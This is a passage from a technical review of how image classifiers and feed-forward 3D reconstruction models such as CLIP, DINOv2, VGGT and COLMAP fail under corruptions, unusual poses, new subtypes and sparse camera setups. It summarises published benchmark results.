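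Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 80% of the images with some corruption and ResNet-50 misclassifies 61%, which is in line with its score. AlexNet's error rate is then 36.5 percentage points higher than on clean images, and ResNet-50's is about 37 points higher. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted images because it started from a lower error rate on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich computed this rise for the corruptions they tested and found that it hardly changed from AlexNet to the ResNets.

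ImageNet-C scores measure errors but not confidence. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) benchmarked both accuracy and calibration on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and later work has generally found that networks become less confident as images degrade. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on four collections of photographs. Corruptions that lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average lowered average confidence by 17 points. The drop in confidence gave some warning of the errors, but it was smaller than the drop in accuracy.

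### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) moved the object without changing the image quality. They bought 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses, cabs and traffic lights, all belonging to ImageNet classes. They rendered the models against a plain background and ran the pictures through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. To check that the renders were realistic, they first rendered each object from 36 common viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own photographs. Its average confidence on the rendered pictures was 0.78.

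They then placed each object at random positions and angles in front of the camera. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Brighter or darker light made little difference.

Random positions put many objects far from the camera, where they look small. The correct answers came mostly from nearby objects, so the 3% figure is not the accuracy for an overturned bus that fills the picture. Rotation clearly matters too. Alcorn and colleagues found errors after turning a correctly classified object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis. Inception-v3 was also far more accurate on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side.

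The median confidence was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. Accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 would therefore have removed most errors, but also more than half of the correct answers for a typical object. Errors above that threshold still occurred at every angle and position. The median object received 240 different wrong labels with high confidence.

AlexNet and ResNet-50 also failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. This overlap is weaker evidence of a general problem if those two networks fail on most poses anyway. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, failed on 75.5% of these same Inception-v3 failures, which is better evidence that the problem is general.

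### Viewpoint, material and background in newer networks

Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, tested three networks developed since 2018, along with older ones, on objects rendered in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. One of the three, OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match images with captions on 400 million pairs from the web. The other two, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, learned from large collections of unlabeled images. The control images show each object from the front, in its original material, on a plain map in natural light. The other images change one factor at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the largest DINOv2 model tested and of ResNet-50, with 160 images in each row.

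| Change from the control image | DINOv2-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Camera above the object | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Object made of glass | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| Living room as background | 38.8% | 7.5% |
| Red light | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Fog | 45.6% | 19.4% |

Both networks lost more than half of their accuracy with an overhead camera. With a glass surface, DINOv2-L lost almost half and ResNet-50 lost more than four fifths. The living room affected DINOv2-L much less than ResNet-50, which scored 21.9% with a rocky desert behind the same objects. ResNet-50, the older network, therefore depended more on the background, as Beery and colleagues' animal classifier did. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, DINOv2-L's apparent improvement in fog comes from three images out of 160.

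DINOv2-L reaches 81% on ImageNet photographs but scored about 37 points lower on the control images, before Leinberger changed any of the factors. Part of this loss comes from confusing similar ImageNet labels, since DINOv2-L named the right broad category, such as "airplane" or "bottle", in 59.7% of the control images. The rest probably comes from how the renders and 3D models look. Alcorn and colleagues kept only the 30 most realistic of about 100 models, which helps explain why their classifier started at 83%. Leinberger's comparisons between rows are more informative than the absolute scores.

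### Skies of the wrong colour

Image networks can handle some images that differ from their training data. In March 2021, Fort published *Out-of-distribution sky color and image segmentation*, which tested a friend's prediction that a network trained on natural photographs could not handle a green sky. Fort photographed a car park at Stanford, recoloured the sky green, purple and yellow, and ran Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects and traces their outlines. It outlined the cars as well as before. A film poster of an astronaut on Mars was a harder test because the sky surrounded the figure. Mask R-CNN still found the astronaut with a confidence of 0.99 when the sky was green.

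The recoloured posters also produced a few false detections. The network labelled part of the astronaut and his bag a horse, with a confidence of 0.47 when the sky was green and 0.22 when it was blue. When the sky was yellow, it labelled the astronaut's helmet camera a bottle. The test used only a handful of pictures, so it shows that a conspicuous change can be harmless, but not how often.

A likely reason is that cars and people appear under the same skies, so sky colour does not help to tell them apart in the way that grass can help to identify cows. Similarly, when Leinberger rendered objects in uniform plastic of nine colours, DINOv2-L's accuracy stayed between 29.7% and 31.8%. A chair can be any colour, so colour is a poor clue to chairs. How strange a picture looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will get it wrong.

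### Known cars from known angles, in new combinations

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, controlled which images the network was trained on. For example, if the training images show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, a Thunderbird from the side is a new combination of a familiar car and a familiar angle.

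Their main dataset consists of 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, giving 25 combinations. They withheld five combinations, so that each model and each range of angles was in exactly one of them. They then trained networks to identify both the model and the range of angles, using some or all of the other 20 combinations. The total number of training images stayed the same, so a network trained on more combinations had fewer images of each. They repeated the experiment with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

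Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on the withheld ones. Madan and colleagues checked that this improvement did not come merely from having training angles closer to the withheld ones. The same networks did somewhat worse on new images of the combinations they had trained on, because the task had become more varied. A developer who compared the networks on an ordinary test set would therefore have picked the one that did worst on the withheld combinations.

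Architecture had the same effect. Two separate networks did much better on the withheld combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the two tasks, but marginally worse on the familiar ones.

To find out why, Madan and colleagues examined individual units, or neurons, inside the networks. For each neuron, they found the car model that activated it most and computed two scores from its average activity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Selectivity compares the activity â for that model with the average activity ā for the others, and invariance measures how little the activity for the preferred model changes with the angle:

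S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

I = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

A neuron whose activity averages 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars has a selectivity (S) of 0.6. If its activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across the angles, its invariance (I) is 0.8. The combined score is the geometric mean √(S × I), here 0.69. A neuron like this responds to a Thunderbird from almost any angle, including one missing from training. Madan and colleagues define the scores for angle-detecting neurons in the same way, swapping the roles of model and angle. Networks whose neurons had higher combined scores did better on the withheld combinations. This is a correlation, so the specialised neurons may not have caused the better results.

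### Taking the sketches out of web-scale data

Researchers can withhold a combination only if they know what is in the training set. That is difficult to know for CLIP, whose training images come from across the web. CLIP classifies an image by picking the caption that matches it best, such as "a photo of a dog", and it does well on sketches and paintings of ImageNet objects. Networks trained only on ImageNet do badly on these, which raised the question of whether CLIP had learned something more general or had trained on many sketches.

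Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, recognising up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data and 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

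They then removed this advantage by finding the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch and deleting every web image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, a relative drop of 10.8%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the same procedure caused a relative drop of 4.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to recognise only about 14% of the sketches, so close copies of the test images explained little of CLIP's lead.

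However, the procedure deleted only sketches unusually similar to a test image, and many others remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that CLIP might combine these with photographs, so that it could recognise a sketch of a dog after training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. In the terms of the car experiment, they had withheld some combinations of object and style, but CLIP had still trained on both the objects and the style.

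Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) withheld the style itself from training. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a classifier on 13,000 of them to sort other images. With a strict threshold, it selected 57 million natural photographs. They also used it to find that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier experiment's training set were renditions. They trained one CLIP model on the natural photographs and another on 57 million random web images, then tested both on the test sets after removing images of the wrong style.

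| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. On most rendition sets, it had about 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on random images, and this share stayed stable as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Adding clear renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy (last row of the table). This largely rules out the possibility that the loss came from the ambiguous images that the strict threshold had also excluded.

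The two studies are more compatible than the second one's challenge to the first suggests. CLIP needs some sketches in its training data, but not close copies of the test sketches. Photographs also helped, since a model trained on more natural photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The 17.8% result is also far above chance. However, CLIP's scores on sketches probably overstate how well it would do on images in a style truly absent from the web.

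### New photographs of the same classes

The images in ImageNet-C are made for testing, so to estimate how much a real change reduces accuracy, researchers collect and label photographs from a new place or taken in a new way. Beery and colleagues did this with their camera traps. WILDS, a set of benchmarks published by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, includes a larger test of the same kind, iWildCam, which also uses photographs from cameras that did not contribute to training. The regional gaps that Inoshita and colleagues found in Japan suggest that better pretrained networks have not removed the problem.

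For everyday objects, two collections from 2019 have become standard. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by following ImageNet's original collection procedure a second time. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet from photographs of objects in unusual positions, from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Leinberger tested current networks on both by comparing the features of each picture with those of ImageNet images and letting the nearest ones vote on the label:

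| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 62.5% | 24.2% | 15.2% |
| CLIP-L, further trained on ImageNet | 87.5% | 77.7% | 64.2% | 32.7% |
| DINOv2-L | 81.1% | 71.3% | 59.4% | 31.6% |
| DINOv3-L | 83.3% | 73.1% | 65.4% | 35.0% |

ImageNetV2 was meant to be as close to ImageNet as possible, but every network in the table scores about 10 to 15 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The newer networks have recovered much of the loss on sketches. On ObjectNet they score roughly twice as high as ResNet-50, but the best of them misclassifies about two thirds of the pictures.

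Scores from different studies are hard to compare. In 2023 experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, OpenAI's smaller CLIP model scored 44% on ObjectNet by matching images to captions, while a larger CLIP model scored 33% in Leinberger's table. Comparing models within a single table is therefore safer than relying on any one score. Leinberger left out models that follow instructions, including chatbots that accept images, because their answers vary with the prompt.

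### Accuracy on the line

When networks' accuracy on a new test set is plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet, those trained on similar data tend to lie close to a single line, even if their architectures and sizes differ. Miller and colleagues called this "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Once other networks have established the line, a developer can often use it to predict a network's accuracy on the new set from its ImageNet accuracy.

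The line is compatible with the theory of underspecification, according to which networks with equal test scores can behave very differently elsewhere, because it describes only what usually happened to networks that people actually trained. Two networks at the same point on the graph can also fail on different pictures. If each gets 60% of the new photographs right, they can disagree about as many as 80% of them. The line therefore predicts a network's average accuracy, but not whether it will classify a particular photograph correctly.

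A network's distance from the line is its effective robustness. If β(A) is the accuracy on the new set that the line predicts for a network with an ImageNet accuracy of A, and A′ is the accuracy it actually achieves, then

effective robustness = A′ − β(A)

The CLIP model trained without close copies of the test sketches had an accuracy of 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on sketches. The line for networks trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% on sketches at that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 31 points. *An Empirical Analysis of the Embedding Space of the DINOv2 Vision Transformer* (Fröhling, 2026) collects published scores that show a similar advantage without using the line. CLIP and the older network ResNet-101 both have an accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-R CLIP has 88.9% and ResNet-101 has 37.7%.

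Fröhling's figures for a third set, ImageNet-A, are 77.1% and 2.7%, but this comparison is biased against ResNet-101 because ImageNet-A's creators chose photographs that a closely related network, ResNet-50, had misclassified.

CLIP lies above the line because of its training data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues restricted that data to natural photographs, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and other renditions fell sharply, and its accuracy on them became similar to that of networks trained on ImageNet. Its effective robustness on new natural photographs, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, did not change. The line therefore describes networks with similar training data, and a network trained on different data can lie on a different line for one test set and on the same line for another.

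In Leinberger's tests, the middle-sized DINOv3 model did much worse on the plastic objects than the other two versions. It scored 8%, compared with 15% for the smaller version and 37% for the larger one, despite scoring 79% on ImageNet. It also scored only 54% on ImageNetV2, where the larger version scored 73%. Because ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, an error in how the model was run seems at least as likely as a real weakness.

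### Overconfidence on unseen subtypes

Su and colleagues measured whether a network's confidence was low when it misclassified new photographs, which accuracy alone does not show. They studied a common kind of covariate shift, in which a new variety of a known category appears, such as the first poodle shown to a classifier that tells dogs from cats.

They divided several image collections into broad categories and split each category into subtypes. The network trained on some subtypes and learned only the name of the broad category. At test time, it had to name the category of new photographs, either of the same subtypes or of subtypes absent from training. The largest test has 25 categories from ImageNet, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held back. Another uses animals and plants from the iNaturalist collection, where the categories are biological orders and the subtypes are species.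 The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Image collection | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen subtypes | Confidence, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Man-made things, 26 categories | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

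In the first row, the network classifies about 607 of every 1,000 photographs of unseen subtypes correctly, but would get 823 right if its confidence scores were accurate. The unseen subtypes in that row come from a larger version of ImageNet, so they might be harder for reasons other than novelty. But in the second row, both halves come from the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the drop in accuracy is slightly larger. All five architectures showed the same pattern.

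Su and colleagues corrupted photographs of the seen subtypes until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the unseen subtypes. Averaged over the four collections, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted photographs and by 9.9 points on the unseen subtypes. The drop was larger for corrupted photographs in every collection, although only three of the 15 corruptions were mild enough to allow a match on iNaturalist.

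The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues described is a possible explanation, since it affects blurred photographs but need not affect a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed. Su and colleagues' measurements of the features are consistent with this. Measured by distance from the seen categories in the network's last layers, the unseen subtypes were slightly less unusual than the seen ones, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. The network had learned only broad categories, and its training did not require it to separate their subtypes.

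The classifier's confidence was a slightly better signal of unseen subtypes, with an AUROC of about 0.72 on the first three collections and 0.56 on iNaturalist. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar photographs flagged only 12% to 16% of the unseen subtypes on the first three and 6% on iNaturalist.

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, reduced the calibration error on unseen subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points for the ImageNet categories and from 19.3 to 8.3 for iNaturalist. Su and colleagues chose the temperature on seen subtypes, because a developer would not have the unseen ones. Confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on unseen subtypes, and temperature scaling could not fix this because it cannot change which of two photographs has the higher confidence.

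The network was better calibrated on unseen subtypes when a category had many subtypes in training. The dog category had 117, and the network remained well calibrated on new kinds of dog. When Su and colleagues raised the number of training subtypes per category from one to four without adding images, the extra calibration error on unseen subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points. As with the cars, the number of images does not explain the effect of variety.

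The main experiments used networks trained from scratch on the broad categories. With a network first trained on ImageNet's 1,000 fine categories, the extra calibration error fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points, and the distance between features became a usable signal, with an AUROC of 0.75. Models trained on far more data may do better, but Su and colleagues did not test them.

### Causes and costs

If a network recognises a rendered bus from the front but not from above, the camera position must be the cause, because nothing else in the scene has changed. How much this matters to a user depends on what share of their photographs is taken from above. By Leinberger's figures, DINOv2-L would be right 41% of the time if a tenth of the images were overhead views and the rest frontal, and 18% of the time if all were overhead views, as from a drone. The experimenter decides how many images of each kind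 to render, so the average score of a controlled test does not predict the error rate in real use.

Collected photographs measure the combined effect of everything that changed, but they don't separate the causes. The 41% error rate at the nine new camera-trap sites reflects the actual mixture of backgrounds, lighting and distances there. Beery and colleagues had to run a further experiment, with the photographs cropped to the animal, to find out how much of the error went away when most of the background was removed. ObjectNet changes viewpoint, background and position together, so nobody can tell from ResNet-50's 15% how much each contributed.

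In Leinberger's results, the ranking of networks on the rendered plastic objects had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on ObjectNet (1 would mean an identical order), but only 0.69 with that on ImageNet. Tests on rendered objects may therefore help a developer choose a network for unusual real photographs, even where the test results cannot predict its error rate. However, the ranking includes several versions of the same networks, so it contains fewer independent comparisons than entries.

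## Stress tests of learned 3D reconstruction

DINOv2-L lost more than half of its accuracy when the camera moved above the object in Leinberger's renders. The camera matters even more in 3D reconstruction, because the network has to estimate where each camera was as well as the shape of the scene. If it misplaces one camera, it also misplaces everything in that camera's photograph.

Three recent studies tested feed-forward reconstruction models on photographs from unusual camera setups: upside down, from the air with little overlap between images, and from widely spaced points around a building. The first two studies also ran the classical program COLMAP on the same scenes, so they show how both learned and classical methods fail.

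### Industrial parts photographed upside down

In *MVM-IOD*, Langendörfer, Hillemann and Ulrich (2026) photographed nine industrial parts, each 7 to 15 cm across, with a camera on a robot arm. The camera took 300 photographs of each part from 20 cm away, and a calibration plate gave the camera's true position and direction for each photograph. Each part appeared on both a plain green background and an aluminium table with profile rails, making 18 scenes.

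The researchers tested two networks, VGGT and π³, a similar model that does not treat any one photograph as the reference view. They had mounted the camera upside down for lack of space, and the photographs were square, unlike most of the networks' training images. In most scenes, the networks' output was visibly wrong, with the part split into several copies that faced different ways.

Rotating the photographs by 180° and changing their aspect ratio to 4:3 helped a great deal, but neither change was enough alone. The table gives the mean rotation error, the average angle between a camera's estimated and true orientation.

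| Method | Green, original | Green, corrected | Aluminium, original | Aluminium, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 56.1° | 2.5° | 94.8° | 58.6° |
| π³ | 18.7° | 2.4° | 88.6° | 47.6° |
| COLMAP | 0.7° (3 of 9 scenes) | not run | 0.7° (9 of 9 scenes) | not run |

After the correction, VGGT's error was within about 2° for five of the parts on aluminium and 122° to 137° for the other four, so no single scene was near its average of 58.6°. Orientations picked at random would be 126.5° off on average, so VGGT's estimates for those four parts were about as good as random. π³ failed on the same four, and for one of them the correction raised π³'s error from 24° to 79°.

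The aluminium table has more texture than the green background. This helped COLMAP and should have helped the networks too, but it didn't, and Langendörfer and colleagues do not explain why. One possibility is that the table's parallel rails look much the same when shifted or rotated by 180°. COLMAP could distinguish them by small marks because it used the full 2840 × 2840 pixels, while VGGT shrank each photograph to 518 × 518, about a thirtieth as many.

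On the green background, COLMAP returned nothing for six of the nine parts, probably for lack of texture. VGGT gave usable answers for those six, with corrected errors between 1° and 6°. On the three parts that both methods solved, VGGT's estimated camera positions were off by 2.3 mm on average and COLMAP's by 0.12 mm. VGGT took 17 seconds per scene. COLMAP took 5 to 10 minutes to find the cameras and another three to four hours to compute a dense surface.

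The surfaces are harder to judge than the cameras. For one part on aluminium, VGGT's cameras were 137° off, but its surface was on average only 0.57 mm from a precise scan of the part. Before computing this average, Langendörfer and colleagues cropped away the surroundings and ignored any point more than 20 mm from the scan. This is a reasonable way to remove background, but it can also remove a second copy of the part from the reconstruction.

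COLMAP also gave a wrong result without reporting a failure. For one part on aluminium, it located the cameras to within 0.3 mm, then returned a surface that was on average 9.5 mm from the scan. The surfaces from other methods that the researchers could align with the scan were 6.7 to 7.9 mm off, so the part was probably difficult to reconstruct.

To test rotation separately, the researchers turned the images of eight computer-rendered scenes upside down. VGGT's mean error rose from 0.96° to 1.49° and π³'s from 0.79° to 2.32°. Both networks evidently rely on objects being the right way up, but this effect is far too small to explain errors of 56° or 95°. The square format and the unfamiliar parts must have contributed, but the experiment does not show how much each did.

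### Drone photographs with less and less overlap

Surveyors usually fly a drone in parallel strips and let neighbouring photographs overlap by 60% to 80%. In *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks*, Wu, Landgraf and colleagues (2025) tested the three models with fewer photographs and with less overlap. MASt3R is a version of DUSt3R with an added output for matching points between images. The test photographs showed three areas of towns and their outskirts from about 80 m up, and the same flights took laser measurements of the ground and buildings.

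The networks could handle images only up to 512 or 518 pixels wide, so Wu and colleagues ran COLMAP twice, once on images shrunk to 512 pixels and once at full resolution. The table gives results for the first area. Accuracy is the average vertical distance to the laser surface, and completeness is the percentage of laser points within 1 m of the reconstruction.

| Photographs | MASt3R | VGGT | COLMAP, 512 pixels | COLMAP, full resolution |
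|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 m, 15% | 0.63 m, 11% | no result | no result |
| 2 | 0.43 m, 14% | 0.42 m, 16% | no result | no result |
| 5 | 0.34 m, 25% | 0.35 m, 26% | 2.63 m, 2% | 0.07 m, 21% |
| 10 | 0.39 m, 39% | 0.49 m, 39% | 0.54 m, 6% | 0.09 m, 37% |
| 38 | 0.44 m, 79% | 1.12 m, 75% | 4.16 m, 18% | 0.06 m, 60% |

COLMAP cannot triangulate from a single photograph. The networks produce a surface from one, but it has holes around buildings and is missing some small towers. With five or more photographs, full-resolution COLMAP was several times more accurate than the networks but slightly to moderately less complete.

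In this area, COLMAP loses that lead if it gets the same small images as the networks. With five or more photographs, it is then less accurate and less complete than either network in the table. In the other two areas, however, COLMAP's accuracy with 38 small photographs was about 0.3 m, against 0.9 m or worse for every network, and its completeness was similar or better. The advantage of full resolution matters to a surveyor, who would never shrink the images, but it is weak evidence about whether learned or classical methods make better use of the same pixels.

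Wu and colleagues reduced the overlap by skipping more photographs between those they used, while keeping the number used at 38, so the set covered a larger area. As overlap fell from 70% to 10%, average completeness over the three areas rose from 30% to 46% for VGGT and fell from 27% to 12% for full-resolution COLMAP. Average accuracy worsened from 0.7 m to 3.2 m for VGGT and from 0.1 m to 0.5 m for COLMAP.

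The difference between silent and visible failure is clearest in the camera positions. The table shows the percentage of the 38 cameras that each method returned and the percentage that it placed within 1 m and 10° of the truth.

| Method | Returned, 70% overlap | Accurate, 70% overlap | Returned, 10% overlap | Accurate, 10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
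| VGGT | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| COLMAP, 512 pixels | 75% | 27% | 13% | 0% |
| COLMAP, full resolution | 85% | 64% | 51% | 11% |

At 10% overlap, DUSt3R and MASt3R placed the cameras an average of more than 100 m from their true positions in all three areas. VGGT's average errors were 6 m, 8 m and 74 m. The networks returned a position for every camera, so a user could not have detected these errors by counting cameras. COLMAP left out half or more of the photographs, which a user would have noticed.

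However, COLMAP also returned cameras that missed the threshold. At 10% overlap and full resolution, these made up 40% of all cameras, though the average position error was only 0.7 to 2.7 m. Some may have missed the threshold because of how the researchers aligned the results with the ground truth. In a run with only five photographs, COLMAP's cameras were 12 cm off in position but 50° off in direction, which is hard to explain otherwise.

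COLMAP's results on small images are a better example of silent failure. In one area at 10% overlap, it placed a few cameras, with an average error of 98 m, about as large as DUSt3R's. With 38 photographs at normal overlap, the surface it reconstructed in the first area was off by 4.16 m. Missing output is a useful warning sign in classical reconstruction, but the output that remains can still be wrong.

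A network's reconstructed surface can also score well when its estimated camera positions are badly wrong. At 70% overlap in the first area, DUSt3R's cameras were 47 m off on average, but its surface was only 0.66 m off. Wu and colleagues aligned the surface and the cameras to the ground truth separately, and they measured surface errors vertically. On flat ground, a road placed 50 m to one side would have almost no vertical error.

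More photographs did not solve the problem for VGGT. With 191 photographs of each area, its average camera error was between 10 and 42 m, and in the area Wu and colleagues illustrate, its reconstruction showed the same buildings in several places. COLMAP split that area into three separate models, each internally consistent. As with the duplicated hedges, the repeated buildings are harder to notice than COLMAP's split.

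The view from above is probably not the main difficulty. *E3D-Bench* (Cong, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 networks. VGGT's average error in the rotation between cameras was only 0.8° on two collections of drone footage, but 77° when some photographs came from the air and others from the ground. The paper attributes such failures largely to a lack of similar examples in training, and notes that networks based on DUSt3R improved substantially when other researchers trained them on air-ground pairs. The rotation error compares cameras with each other, so it can stay small while errors build up across a large map.

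### Ten photographs around a building

In *When Wider Views Fail*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) varied how far the camera travelled around a building while keeping the number of images at ten. They used Google Earth Studio to create images of the Transamerica Pyramid and a building in downtown Toronto along arcs from 30° to a full circle. Neighbouring images are about 3° apart on the shortest arc and at least 36° apart on the full circle.

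The researchers tested VGGT, Pi3X (an extended version of π³) and VGGT-Ω, a 2026 successor to VGGT. In place of a measured shape, they used a pseudo-reference for each building, which VGGT-Ω reconstructed from 70 images taken all around it. They then aligned each ten-image reconstruction with the pseudo-reference as a whole. If a network had produced several copies of the building, all of them counted.

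Precision P is the share of reconstructed points that lie close to the reference surface, and recall R is the share of the reference surface that has a reconstructed point close to it. "Close" means within 1% of the diagonal of a box around the building. The F-score combines the two:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

If a network returns two complete copies of a building and only one lines up with the reference, recall is 100%, precision is about 50% and the F-score is about 67%. The table gives the F-scores, with the Toronto building first and the pyramid second.

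| Arc | VGGT | Pi3X | VGGT-Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 77%, 54% | 86%, 75% | 81%, 78% |
| 60° | 72%, 60% | 73%, 76% | 89%, 81% |
| 90° | 66%, 61% | 53%, 81% | 85%, 82% |
| 135° | 58%, 41% | 14%, 69% | 84%, 90% |
| 180° | 10%, 20% | 15%, 26% | 82%, 91% |
| 360° | 24%, 9% | 15%, 15% | 86%, 95% |

On wide arcs, VGGT and Pi3X produced several displaced copies of each building, though parts of the façades were still recognisable. Pi3X's reconstruction of the pyramid from the full circle was so scattered that its average distance from the reference was 1.86 times the diagonal of the box.

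VGGT-Ω kept each building in one piece, without copies, at every arc. This is more convincing than its exact scores, because VGGT-Ω also produced the references. If it makes a façade slightly too flat with both 10 and 70 images, the error does not lower its score. This bias cannot explain why the other two networks collapsed, since both scored much better against the same references on narrow arcs.

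Two buildings are too few to establish the angle at which such a network usually fails. At 135°, Pi3X's score had dropped to 14% for the Toronto building but was still 69% for the pyramid. A wider arc also reduces the overlap between photographs, turns the camera further between them, and brings new sides of the building into view, so the failure can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Li and colleagues did not run COLMAP, so the test does not show whether a classical program would have left gaps or made mistakes.

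*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) shows a similar failure in Depth Anything 3, another feed-forward model. When a drone's camera rolled during a flight towards a tower, the model's reconstruction contained several copies of the tower. On a ride over a snowfield, where the ground looks much the same everywhere, the model estimated that the camera had hardly moved. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to show the advantages of their own model, VGGT-Ω, so the examples do not indicate how often Depth Anything 3 fails.

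### How one building becomes several

A depth map gives the distance of each pixel from the camera, but placing the pixel in the scene also requires the camera. For photograph i,

X = Cᵢ + D · Rᵢ r

where Cᵢ is the camera's position, Rᵢ is its orientation, D is the pixel's depth, and r is the pixel's line of sight relative to the camera, scaled to a depth of 1. Suppose a façade is 100 m away and the network estimates its depth perfectly but gets the camera's orientation wrong by 10°. The façade then moves sideways by 2 × 100 × sin(5°), or about 17 m. If another photograph of the same façade has the right orientation, the model contains two façades 17 m apart. Each comes from a smooth depth map, so each looks intact.

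In classical reconstruction, the same mistake usually conflicts with the photograph. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10° camera error would put the façade's features about 176 pixels from where they appear in the image. Bundle adjustment tries to reduce these differences, and the program discards matches that still don't fit. If too few matches remain, it leaves the photograph out.

A feed-forward network gives every pixel a position without running such a test. The usual classical measure of error is also useless if each point is compared only with its own photograph, because a point computed from a pixel always projects back onto that pixel, however wrong the depth or the camera is. Langendörfer and colleagues left this measure out for VGGT and π³ because it would have been zero. Comparing points across photographs would reveal many conflicts, but this must be done separately, and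 VGGT's confidence scores are not a substitute for it.

Li and colleagues point out that VGGT has separate output heads for cameras, depth maps and 3D points, and that its architecture does not force them to agree. A user can take the points directly from one head or compute them from the depth maps and cameras, and the results differ. On the green backgrounds in *MVM-IOD*, the direct points were 0.93 mm from the scan on average, and the computed points were 1.45 mm from it. Pi3X also uses its estimated cameras to place the points from each photograph, so an error in a camera estimate can displace an otherwise plausible surface.

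VGGT-Ω outputs only depth maps and cameras, and its training penalises errors in the points computed from both. Li and colleagues suggest that this is one reason it keeps buildings in one piece. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, however, removing this penalty and another for matching raised the average point error only from 0.073 to 0.078. Increasing the number of training sequences from about two thousand to two million cut the error from 0.275 to 0.073. The amount of training data therefore seems to matter more than the two penalties, at least on the six datasets in that average, which were not made to test wide arcs.

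### What the networks match and what they fill in

In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) looked inside DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 and found evidence that these networks both memorise what scenes usually look like and compare photographs the way COLMAP does. A network that only memorised would probably fail on most unfamiliar scenes, while the type of scene should hardly matter to one that compared photographs, as long as they shared enough detail.

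They looked for epipolar geometry, the rule that limits where a point in one photograph can appear in another. For two identical cameras side by side, the matching point must lie in the same row of pixels. For any two cameras, it must lie on a particular line, which follows from

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

x₁ and x₂ are the point's pixel coordinates in the two photographs, each with a 1 added as a third number. F is a 3 × 3 matrix that depends only on the cameras. None of the three networks was trained to predict F.

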